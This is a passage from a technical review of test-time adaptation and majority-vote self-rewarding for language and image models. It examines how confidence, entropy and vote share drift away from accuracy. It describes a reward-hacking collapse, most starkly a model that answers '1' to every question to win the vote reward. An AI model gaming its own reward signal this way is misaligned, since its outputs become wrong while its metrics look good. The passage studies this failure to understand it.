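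Snow was the worst case. Average accuracy across all 15 corruptions rose from 39.8% to 52.8%, and accuracy fell only on snow and frost. The drop on snow depends on the set-up. Tan and colleagues ran Tent with another version of ViT-Base, which had a nearly identical average accuracy before adaptation, and accuracy on snow rose from 43.4% to 55.6%.

To prevent the collapse, Zhang and colleagues replaced Tent's loss with one that gives the model a "don't know" option and limits how far the uncertainty on each image can move from its original value. With this loss, accuracy on snow reached 58.7%. Because they left the rest of Tent unchanged, the result is good evidence that unrestrained sharpening caused the collapse.

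*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-100-C when the type of corruption kept changing. As accuracy fell, confidence rose and the predictions became concentrated on a few classes. Unlike average confidence, this concentration is a useful warning of the failure, but a batch that really contained only a few classes would produce the same pattern.

### Drift away from the training images

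Press and colleagues explain the rise and fall using embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images internally. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using three collections of corrupted images. They grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters, one for each broad category, and measured how tight and well separated the clusters were. They also measured how far the cluster centres lay from the average embeddings of clean images in the same categories, using the clean images as a substitute for the training images.

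The clusters became more distinct in over 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. Their distance from the clean images changed little while accuracy was rising, and sometimes shrank. Later it grew, and the datasets where it grew most tended to lose the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). On this account, Tent first sharpens the clusters while they are still close to where the final layer, which Tent leaves fixed, learned to recognise them. After many more steps the clusters are still tight, but they have moved to where the final layer misclassifies them.

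Average confidence therefore rises with accuracy early on, but its rise does not show how much accuracy has improved. Later, confidence stays high or keeps rising while accuracy falls, so it does not show when accuracy peaked. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) makes the same point about an entropy-based accuracy estimate, which rises under Tent whether or not accuracy does.

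The evidence for the drift is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy. The evidence that test images move towards training images in the early phase is also mixed. In the original Tent experiments on CIFAR-100-C, recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ brought the features closer to those of clean images, but the full method moved them further from those and closer to the features of a model adapted with the true labels. The two studies used different datasets and measures of distance, which may explain the conflict.

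Collapse is not inevitable. Press and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as an outlier on which Tent kept its accuracy even after 100 million images. They also estimated accuracy by counting how many predictions change during adaptation.

### Level before and after adaptation

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE with and without adaptation on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

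| Model and images | Adaptation | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | none | 17.9% | 0.126 |
| | new $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 33.7% | 0.027 |
| | Tent | 43.1% | 0.085 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | none | 38.0% | 0.177 |
| | new $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 40.4% | 0.134 |
| | Tent | 42.3% | 0.178 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-C | none | 39.8% | 0.075 |
| | Tent | 53.9% | 0.088 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-R | none | 52.5% | 0.050 |
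| | Tent | 54.2% | 0.074 |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Tent's improvement in calibration came from recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which cut the ECE from 0.126 to 0.027 (middle row). The entropy step then tripled the ECE while adding more than nine points of accuracy. On ImageNet-R, the entropy step cancelled the whole improvement from recomputing. ViT-Base normalises each image separately, so it has no batch values to recompute, and its ECE rose on both datasets.

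For ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, however, ECE rose by only a little more than one point while accuracy rose by 14, so confidence must have risen roughly as much as accuracy. Before any collapse, confidence can therefore remain a fair guide to how often the model is right.

Lee and colleagues found larger errors when they used average confidence directly as an estimate of accuracy. After Tent, the estimate was off by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, 17.3 on CIFAR-100-C and 20.7 on ImageNet-C. When they adapted one model through all 15 corruptions without resetting it, the error on CIFAR-10-C grew to 41.1 points. This is hard to reconcile with Press and colleagues' description of CIFAR-10 as stable, and suggests that stability there depends on the settings. Not all of the error comes from adaptation. For an unadapted ResNet-50, Press and colleagues found that average confidence differed from true accuracy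 by 10 points on ImageNet-C and by 26 on average across 23 datasets.

Later papers mostly report a change in the same direction. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that on ImageNet-C, ECE tends to increase as adapted models overtake the original in accuracy. In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), Tent's confidence in uncertain predictions grew as adaptation went on, often with worse calibration. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) studies models that match images to text. It isolates the sharpening by looking only at images whose top class stayed the same, where a gain in confidence cannot reflect a better answer.

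Besides sharpening, a mismatch between the images used for adaptation and classification also contributes to excess confidence in those models. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) identifies this problem in methods that adapt the text prompt to altered copies of an image and then classify the original.

### Ranking before and after adaptation

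Confidence can be poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers before adaptation begins. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how well it did so for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. The AUROC was 0.684 on clean images and 0.588 on very noisy ones, the kind that adaptation is supposed to help with.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well confidence ranked correct predictions above wrong ones before and after Tent. They used a false positive rate, which is the share of correct predictions flagged by a confidence threshold that flags 95% of the wrong ones. Lower is better, and a signal with no information scores about 95%. Tent failed on snow and frost, and the ranking got much worse on both. On snow, the rate rose from 69.1% to 95.1%, so confidence had become useless for finding errors by this test. On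 frost, it rose from 64.1% to 87.7%, although accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. On the other 13 corruptions, where Tent raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 58.0%, the rate barely changed, from 67.6% to 66.8%.

A plot of confidence values can exaggerate the loss of ranking. Zhang and colleagues mixed noisy ImageNet images with images from unknown classes and found that, after entropy minimisation, confidence was almost identical on correct predictions, wrong predictions and unknown classes. But Tent's false positive rate in that setting was 71.9%, only two percentage points worse than without adaptation. The confidence values had probably bunched near one while mostly keeping their order.

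That bunching matters to anyone who keeps using an old confidence threshold. *SoC* (2026) compared several ways of adapting CLIP, a model that matches images to text, by measuring accuracy only on predictions above a given confidence. At every threshold, the unadapted model was more accurate than the versions tuned by entropy minimisation, often by 5–10%. This test reflects both the overall level of confidence and how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, because a general rise in confidence lets more wrong predictions over a fixed threshold even if the ranking is unchanged.

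Choosing a new confidence threshold after adaptation can recover some of the lost information. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses an adapted model's own confidence to calculate a lower bound on its error rate. The method can work even when the overall level of confidence is inaccurate, as long as adaptation has not also destroyed how confidence ranks correct predictions relative to wrong ones.

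## Majority-vote rewards on large training sets

In TTRL, the model trains on the same questions it is tested on. Self-Rewarded Training, a method from 2025, applies the same vote reward to thousands of ordinary training problems and then tests the model on different ones. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 sampled solutions per problem. A solution's advantage was its score minus the average score of the other 31. A weak penalty (β = 0.001) discouraged drift from the starting model. For comparison, they trained a copy of the model on the true answers. They tested both models on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC competitions.

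At first the two models improved at about the same rate. The vote-trained model peaked somewhere between steps 400 and 600, at roughly double its starting accuracy and about three quarters of what the model trained on true answers eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the other model kept improving slowly. One pass through DAPO takes 1,087 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen any problem twice, and repeated training on the same questions can't have caused it.

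The results on other training sets were milder. On 12,000 problems from MATH, the vote matched the true answers at first, and accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. On 919 old AIME problems, accuracy held up for ten passes. But those ten passes took only about 575 steps, about when accuracy peaked on DAPO, so this run is little evidence about long training. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

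The developers suspect that harder problems make the collapse happen sooner. They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO for three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the whole set, and saw no collapse. It made little difference whether they chose the easy problems by the starting model's true success rate or by its vote share, which suggests that vote share was a usable guide to difficulty before training. However, the average reward on the easy problems soon settled near 0.9, and the run may instead have been stable because this left the model little to learn from.

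### One answer to every question

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered essentially every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols followed by a final answer of 1. For example, when asked before training how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are 8), the model began a sensible derivation. After training, it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a 1.

A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward, but so does any model that settles on one answer to each question, right or wrong. A constant answer is probably the easiest of these to learn, because the model can ignore the question. It also works immediately on new problems, whereas a model that had only become certain about past problems would still produce split votes on the next batch. The developers think the steady supply of new problems pushes the model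 towards a constant answer.

Once most of the model's solutions to a problem end in the same wrong answer, the majority-vote reward keeps the model giving that answer. If 31 solutions end in 1 and one ends in the correct answer, the correct solution gets an advantage of −1 and each of the others gets +0.03. If all 32 agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to move the model away from the wrong answer.

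The penalty was too weak to prevent this. Suppose the starting model would answer 1 to some question only once in a million samples. Making that answer certain requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(10^6)=13.8$, which subtracts 0.014 from the objective at β = 0.001. Raising the vote share on the question from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5. The random text increases the penalty because the starting model would rarely write it, so the penalised objective is higher with sensible text before the 1. But the vote depends only on the final answer, so the small penalty was all that discouraged random text.

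### Vote share and entropy come apart

In the collapsed model, vote share is close to one while token entropy is very high. Before training, high vote share and low entropy both tend to accompany correct answers, so it may seem odd that they can separate this far. The reason is that the total entropy of a solution $y$ has two parts. Since the solution determines its final answer $a$,

$$H(y)=H(a)+H(y\mid a).$$

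The first part is uncertainty about the answer, and the second is uncertainty about the text that leads to it. Vote share reflects only the first part, and the vote reward reduces only that part. In the collapsed model, the first part is almost zero and the second is large.

Monitoring entropy would have revealed that something was wrong with this model, but it isn't a reliable check. When He and colleagues trained a different model on majority votes, its entropy fell faster than when it was trained on true answers.

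### Vote share during training

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO twice, once with rewards based on the majority vote and once with rewards based on the true answers. They used 64 problems per step, eight solutions per problem and no penalty for drift. Early on, the model trained on the vote matched or beat the one trained on the true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell.

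These curves contain more information about the accuracy signal than their labels suggest. The average vote reward over a batch is the average vote share, and the average reward under the true answers is single-answer accuracy. Both rewards are always 0 or 1, so their averages can't differ by more than the fraction of solutions on which they disagree:

$$\big|\,\text{average vote share}-\text{single-answer accuracy}\,\big|\le 1-\text{reward accuracy}.$$

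With a reward accuracy of 0.9, for example, the average vote share is within 10 points of single-answer accuracy on the same samples. When reward accuracy is near zero, the two rewards disagree on almost every solution, so single-answer accuracy must be about one minus the average vote share.

That second case occurred when He and colleagues trained the smaller base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its vote reward reached 1.0 by step 180, and its reward accuracy was near zero by step 200. By then, the average vote share overstated accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points.

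The relationship between vote share and accuracy also reverses during a run. Both rise while the model is improving, but during the collapse vote share keeps rising as accuracy falls. If someone used a few marked answers early in training to calibrate an estimate of accuracy from vote share, their later estimates would keep rising while becoming less and less accurate.

These curves put a lower limit on ECE, although they measure neither ECE nor AUROC. The average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups can't be smaller than the gap between their overall averages. For Qwen2.5-1.5B around step 200, the ECE of vote share against single-answer accuracy must therefore have been close to 1.

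The curves don't determine the AUROC. Suppose the average vote share is 0.8 and half the majority answers are right. The AUROC is 1 if the share is 1 on every question the majority gets right and 0.6 on the rest, but it is 0.5 if the share is 0.8 on every question. Telling these cases apart requires knowing each question's vote share and whether its majority answer is right, at several points in training. After a complete collapse, the AUROC matters little because there are almost no correct answers left to rank.

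### Why accuracy rises first

The convergence theorem describes a model that votes on the same question repeatedly. In a single pass through DAPO, each training question appears once and the benchmark questions don't appear at all, so almost all of the change in the model's answer to a given question must come from training on other questions. This helps explain how a reward that is often wrong can still raise accuracy.

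Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the parameter updates that the vote and the true answers would produce from the same solutions. They measured how well two updates align by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Much of any update is specific to the questions in the batch. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two true-answer updates computed from separate halves of a batch had a cosine of only 0.61. A vote update from one half and a true-answer update from the other had a cosine of 0.60, so the vote was about as good a substitute as the data could show. After correcting for the choice of questions, Wilson and colleagues estimated cosines between 0.997 and 1.013 across five models. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

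Wrong votes did so little damage because most of the change in the model's output on a question came from training on other questions. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution was less than 1% of that change. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

What matters, then, is whether the errors from many wrong votes add up. For $n$ error vectors with root-mean-square length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\bar\rho$, the length of the sum is given by

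$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\Big\|^2=n s^2\big(1+(n-1)\bar\rho\big).$$

The useful part of the update shares a direction across questions, so in a large batch it outgrows errors that point in unrelated directions. The sum of 100 errors of equal length is about 10 times as long as one error if their directions are unrelated, and 100 times as long if they all point the same way. At the start of training, the average alignment between errors was at most 0.0004, about what random rewards would give, compared with 0.007 to 0.022 for the true-answer updates.

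Wilson and colleagues also tested this by corrupting the true rewards. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same fraction systematically, targeting the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it.

On their account, vote training should fail when errors are shared between questions, as with a widespread misconception. Answering 1 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error. Perhaps wrong votes are scattered at first and mostly cancel out, until some answer or habit becomes common across many questions at once and the wrong votes begin to reinforce it everywhere. This is a conjecture, since the alignment figures above come from the start of training. Even when vote training did not collapse, training on the true answers ended with higher majority accuracy on held-out problems.

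Majority accuracy can also fall sharply, as *Co-rewarding* (2025) found for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base during vote training on MATH. Sharpening alone would have left it unchanged. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse in their own runs to the reward making the model certain of wrong top answers. That can explain why a model fails to correct its errors, but not why majority answers that were right become wrong.

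### Settings that delay the collapse

He and colleagues varied four settings to see whether poor tuning was to blame. For the vote reward, the number of solutions per question and the size of the mini-batch had large effects:

| Setting | Outcome on DAPO |
|---|---|
| 64 questions split into 64 separate updates | collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 solutions per question | collapse within 180 steps |
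| 16 solutions per question | collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer solutions per question | stable for the whole pass |

Splitting a batch into many updates hurts because the later updates use votes from a model that has since changed. The harm from extra solutions is more surprising, since they make the vote more reliable. He and colleagues attribute it to a larger sample strengthening the majority's signal. Large groups probably also hurt because they keep producing updates for longer. When the majority answer has a probability of 0.95, eight solutions all agree 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them when they do, but 32 solutions all agree only 19% of the time.

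Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the solutions are, also mattered. Low temperatures made the model certain too early. A high temperature kept it stable for longer but lowered its peak accuracy.

Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues conclude that such penalties don't address the underlying instability, but the penalty they tested was too weak to show that. Even with a fixed reference model, β = 0.005 allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. Keeping the vote share well below one would require a far larger β, which might also prevent much of the early improvement.

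A final, longer run combined the most stable settings, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

### Differences between models

He and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind "universally" produce a rise and then a fall, and that collapse is inevitable once confidence and correctness no longer line up. Their comparison of four models on DAPO is less uniform than that:

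| Model | Training before the vote reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | fine-tuned for reasoning | reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | pretraining only | reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | fine-tuned on example answers | early improvement, then collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B | pretraining only | collapse by step 40 |

By the inequality above, the first model's average vote share stayed within 20 points of its single-answer accuracy throughout the run. This bound is still loose, and because of lucky hits it doesn't mean that 80% of the votes were right.

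Specialising a model in maths can help, as fine-tuning for reasoning does. In a wider comparison of 11 models, He and colleagues found that a Qwen model specialised in maths was stable, while every Llama model eventually collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable with majority-vote rewards on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on the same problems even as its reward rose. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on science questions, had a sudden jump in reward followed by a decline.

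Larger models were not more stable in He and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the 8-billion-parameter version of a maths-trained Llama model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. These models are all small by current standards, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

The stable models may not have trained for long enough to collapse, so they don't refute the claim that every model eventually does. At He and colleagues' default settings, a run is one pass through DAPO, or about 270 steps, and their best-tuned model lasted until about step 1,000. A model that hasn't collapsed by step 270 could be stable or could collapse later. For the same reason, the experiments can't establish that every model collapses. They support the narrower claim that collapse is common on large question sets and that its timing depends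 heavily on the model.

Comparing these two models by vote share would also have been misleading. The reasoning model's average vote share stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 1.0. At step 200, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the higher vote share but was almost always wrong.

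## Majority-vote rewards on small test sets

TTRL trains a model on the test questions themselves. It is meant for someone who has a few dozen or a few hundred unanswered questions and wants the model to do better on those. Collapse is much rarer here than on DAPO, and accuracy can rise a great deal. But training has also pushed up the vote share on the same questions whose accuracy a user would want to estimate.

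### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark. Because the benchmarks are small, they repeated each question many times, making 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 30 through AMC and 10 through MATH500. The table gives single-answer accuracy before and after training for four of their models. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

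| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

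The gains also carry over to questions outside the training set. When Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the AIME problems alone, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.7% to 65.5% (*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*).

Sharpening alone can't explain all of this, because it can raise accuracy only to the initial majority accuracy. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, single-answer accuracy ended more than 20 points above that limit. Majority accuracy rose too, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

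Part of the improvement comes from the model more often giving a final answer that software can find. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary TTRL with the same model on 370 of the MATH500 problems, as a baseline for their own method. Their software could find no final answer in 33% of the model's outputs before training and in under 2% afterwards. Single-answer accuracy rose from 21.9% to 69.6%. Even if every newly readable answer was correct, those answers would account for only 31 of the 48 points gained.

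About three quarters of the gain came in the first 15 of 90 updates. The change between updates 30 and 90 does look like sharpening, because single-answer accuracy rose by another four points while majority accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.2%.

### Why wrong labels can still help

Zuo and colleagues give several reasons why training works when many of the votes are wrong. Reinforcement learning tolerates some noise in its rewards. The model also votes again at every step, so its labels improve as it does. Their main reason is the "lucky hit", which happens when the majority answer is wrong and a different wrong answer correctly gets a reward of zero. In their AIME run, majority accuracy rarely passed 50%, but reward accuracy never fell below 75%.

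Lucky hits depend on the wrong answers being scattered, but training on the majority vote makes them converge. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, reward accuracy falls towards zero as that answer's vote share rises towards one. The lucky-hit explanation therefore works best early in training, when most of the improvement happens.

TTRL comes closer to matching training on the true answers when more of the votes are right. Zuo and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost the same learning curve for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Shen and colleagues got a similar result with the 1.5B model, which reached 69.6% with votes and 70.9% with true answers. But when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, it reached 49.5% with votes and 88.2% with true answers.

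### Fewer problems, no collapse

He and colleagues tested whether a small training set prevents collapse. They drew random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the vote reward kept rising while true accuracy fell. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

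Their explanation is that a small set changes the model's answers to those problems and leaves its general behaviour alone. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the model trained on 512. (This is presumably an average per token. Over a whole solution, making an answer certain that began with a probability of 0.5 takes a KL divergence of at least 0.69.)

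The small runs may also be stable for the simpler reason that training has mostly stopped. GRPO makes no update from a question once all the solutions to it agree. With 32 problems, every problem comes up at every step, so the solutions to each one can soon agree, and later steps then change the model very little. With 512 problems, each one comes up only once every 16 steps, so disagreement probably lasts longer.

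The limit between 128 and 512 problems applies to this model and these hard problems. TTRL improved every model in the table on MATH500, which has 500 problems. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 600 of the hardest MATH problems for 240 updates, its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 79.8%.

### Thirty-two problems with wrong majorities

In the stable run on 32 random problems, the vote share rose to one and true accuracy on those problems stayed high. To test whether the run was stable because most of the votes were right, He et al. chose 32 problems on which the votes were wrong.

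They sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem from the untrained model and kept the problems whose most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. The 40% threshold mattered because training would use only eight samples per vote. A wrong answer with a small lead over 64 samples could easily lose a vote among eight, but one with more than 40% would usually win again. They then trained on 32 of these problems with the same settings as before.

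One or two of the 32 votes matched the true answer at a few early steps, but none did after about 100 steps. The vote share kept rising and then levelled off, so the model's answers came to agree on problems where its majority accuracy was zero. Its accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which it had not trained on.

The result favours this training method, because the model improved at competition problems in general, but vote share is a very poor estimate of accuracy on the 32 problems. Every majority answer is wrong, so single-answer accuracy approaches zero as the vote share approaches one. In the run on random problems, the vote share rose in the same way, but the answers were mostly correct. A user could not tell the two runs apart from vote share alone.

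The two outcomes can differ because they depend on different effects of the same update. Accuracy on AIME depends on how the 32 problems together change the parameters that all questions share, and Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes can leave the direction of this combined change almost unchanged. The vote share on a training problem also depends on that problem's own reward. This reward has little effect at a single visit, but it favours the same wrong answer at each of hundreds of visits, so the effects accumulate.

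He and colleagues chose the problems because their majority votes were wrong, so the run doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It also doesn't show whether the learning depended on the votes. Perhaps almost any reward would have trained this base model to lay out its solutions and finish them.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems chosen at random from MATH500. The reward was the average log-probability of the solution's tokens, so these runs are evidence about confidence, not votes. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight solutions per step. After each step, the researchers checked the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next token.

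On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether that answer was correct. On two problems it went from wrong to right, and on one from right to wrong. The model became more confident on all 25. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the most confident of the eight solutions was usually correct.

In a further test, the model was trained separately on each of six problems where its most confident solution was mostly wrong. Each time, it became more confident in its wrong answer, but its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The same split therefore appears with a single training problem, since training improved answers elsewhere while confidence became a worse guide to accuracy. The two test problems were favourable choices, though. The model's answers to them had also changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly, so it was evidently close to solving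 them already.

### Problems that got worse

A model's average accuracy on a benchmark can rise even as its accuracy on many individual questions falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models with TTRL and, for each problem in MATH500 and AIME 2025, compared the fraction of correct samples at the first three checkpoints with the fraction at the last five.

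They call a problem "degraded" if that fraction started at 0.5 or more and fell by over 0.2, and "learned" if it started below 0.15 and ended at 0.5 or more. By these definitions, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned. The model reliably solved another 44.5% from start to finish.

The three models differ so much that the average describes none of them. On MATH500:

| Model | Degraded | Learned |
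|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Nearly four fifths of the degraded problems come from Llama on MATH500. Lin and colleagues say the damage is worst when a model is good enough to produce plausible wrong answers but too weak to recover from them. On AIME 2025, the same Llama model got almost everything wrong from the start, so its results could not get much worse.

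The reported ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one makes the method look worse than it is. A problem counts as learned only if the model goes from almost never solving it to mostly solving it, but a fall of 0.2 in its solve rate is enough to count as degraded. If the model goes from solving a problem 40% of the time to solving it every time, the problem is counted as "marginal stable", not learned.

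The Llama figures are also inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report that the fraction of correct samples fell by an average of 0.63 on the degraded problems. With over half the benchmark degraded, overall accuracy should have dropped by around 36 points, but they report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two figures may come from different points in training.

The run may also have been harsher than usual. It made 30 passes through MATH500, three times as many as Zuo and colleagues used to get the same model to 61.6%. It also used a mini-batch size of one, which caused the fastest collapse in He and colleagues' tests on DAPO. The count for Llama is therefore better evidence that heavy damage can happen than of how much damage to expect.

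The paper's term "match rate" needs care, because it has two definitions. In the introduction it is the fraction of problems whose majority answer is correct, which is majority accuracy. In the formulas and the analysis of individual problems it is the fraction of samples that match the majority answer, which is vote share. The second meaning is the relevant one when Lin and colleagues describe the match rate of a wrong answer rising until the correct answer disappears. (The counts of degraded and learned problems use neither. They rest on the fraction of samples that are correct.)

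The paper's main finding about how problems degrade is that the correct answer disappears from the votes. Among the MATH500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Problems that had degraded rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues propose tracking how often the majority answer changes as an early warning.

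### Reward accuracy and the vote share

Reward accuracy is a poor way to spot this kind of damage. Shen and colleagues sorted the errors in the vote reward into false positives, where a wrong solution is rewarded because it matches the majority, and false negatives, where a correct solution gets no reward. In their MATH500 run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reward accuracy was 94.7% over the first 15 updates and 94.2% over the last 15, when false positives made up 82% of the errors.

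The overall reward accuracy looks good because it includes many zeros that were easy to get right. Of the 92,160 rewards given over the whole run, 30,498 were zeros for wrong answers that were not the majority. A user could have a reward accuracy of 94% and still be training the model towards the same few mistakes on every pass.

False positives dominate because training on the majority vote sharpens the model towards its most common answer and removes minority answers. A false negative can occur only when the correct answer is in the minority. Once the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every reward error on that question is a false positive.

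These counts also show exactly how far the vote share was from accuracy. The vote rewards the true positives and the false positives, while the correct solutions are the true positives and the false negatives. Over $N$ solutions, therefore,

$$\text{average vote share}-\text{single-answer accuracy}=\frac{\text{false positives}-\text{false negatives}}{N}.$$

Shen and colleagues published full counts for three ordinary TTRL runs, which give the following averages over all the samples drawn in training:

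| Model and problems | Vote share | Single-answer accuracy | Reward accuracy | Share of positive rewards that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 65.7% | 62.2% | 94.1% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 82.0% | 59.4% | 75.7% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 78.9% | 41.5% | 61.5% | 48% |

Vote share was still a good estimate of single-answer accuracy for the Qwen model, only 3.5 points too high. For Llama, it was 23 points too high on MATH500 and 37 points too high on AMC. Llama had the higher vote share on both sets, so a user who compared the two models on MATH500 by vote share alone would have picked the less accurate one.

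A single problem shows what a false positive does over many visits. One MATH500 question asks for the smallest integer at which a certain function is defined. The answer is 1, and a common mistake gives 3. Shen and colleagues' own method, which uses a second model to check the majority answer before rewarding it, rejected 3 and rewarded the minority who answered 1. By the end, that model gave the correct answer in 24 of 32 samples. The model trained by ordinary TTRL answered 3 in all 32. (They chose this example because the contrast was so large.)

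### Real gains and an unmeasured signal

There is strong evidence that TTRL improves models on small test sets. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) used TTRL as the baseline for a more elaborate reward and ran it with three seeds on each of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose on 40 of them, and the average gain across all 42 was 20.4 points. The 42 results aren't independent, since 14 of them use subsets of MATH500, but they cover seven models from four developers.

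Collapse also seems avoidable at this scale. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, both the vote reward and true accuracy rose and then levelled off. Shen and colleagues extended five finished TTRL runs, in three cases to at least twice the original computing time. Accuracy rose by up to 3.5 points in three of the five runs and fell by no more than 2 points in the other two.

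Liao and colleagues found an exception on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where TTRL lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Mehrish and Vascon themselves say the underlying danger is that a systematic mistake becomes the most common answer. But it is hard to dispute that TTRL usually helps on maths problems that a model can already solve some of the time.

A gain in accuracy does not show whether the vote share can still be trusted. In the Llama run on AMC, single-answer accuracy rose from 12.4% to 49.5%. In the final test, Shen and colleagues drew 32 samples for each of the 40 problems; 20 problems had at least one correct sample and the other 20 had none. Since 49.5% of all samples were correct, the model must have been right about 99% of the time on the first 20.

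Vote share might still have separated the half of the problems the model got right from the half it got wrong, if its wrong answers remained divided. If the model had settled on one wrong answer to each problem it missed, as it had on one right answer to each of the others, vote share would have been useless for finding the errors. A gain of 20 points is compatible with either case, and telling them apart requires the true answers and the vote share on each problem after training.

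## Self-certainty, entropy and probability as rewards

The best evidence that a signal can still indicate accuracy after a model is trained to maximise it comes from self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with self-certainty as the only reward and found that it was still higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones. It also separated the two better than it did in a model trained on true answers. Later runs of the same method went much worse, and entropy and probability have failed as rewards in different ways.

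### Ranking after training on self-certainty

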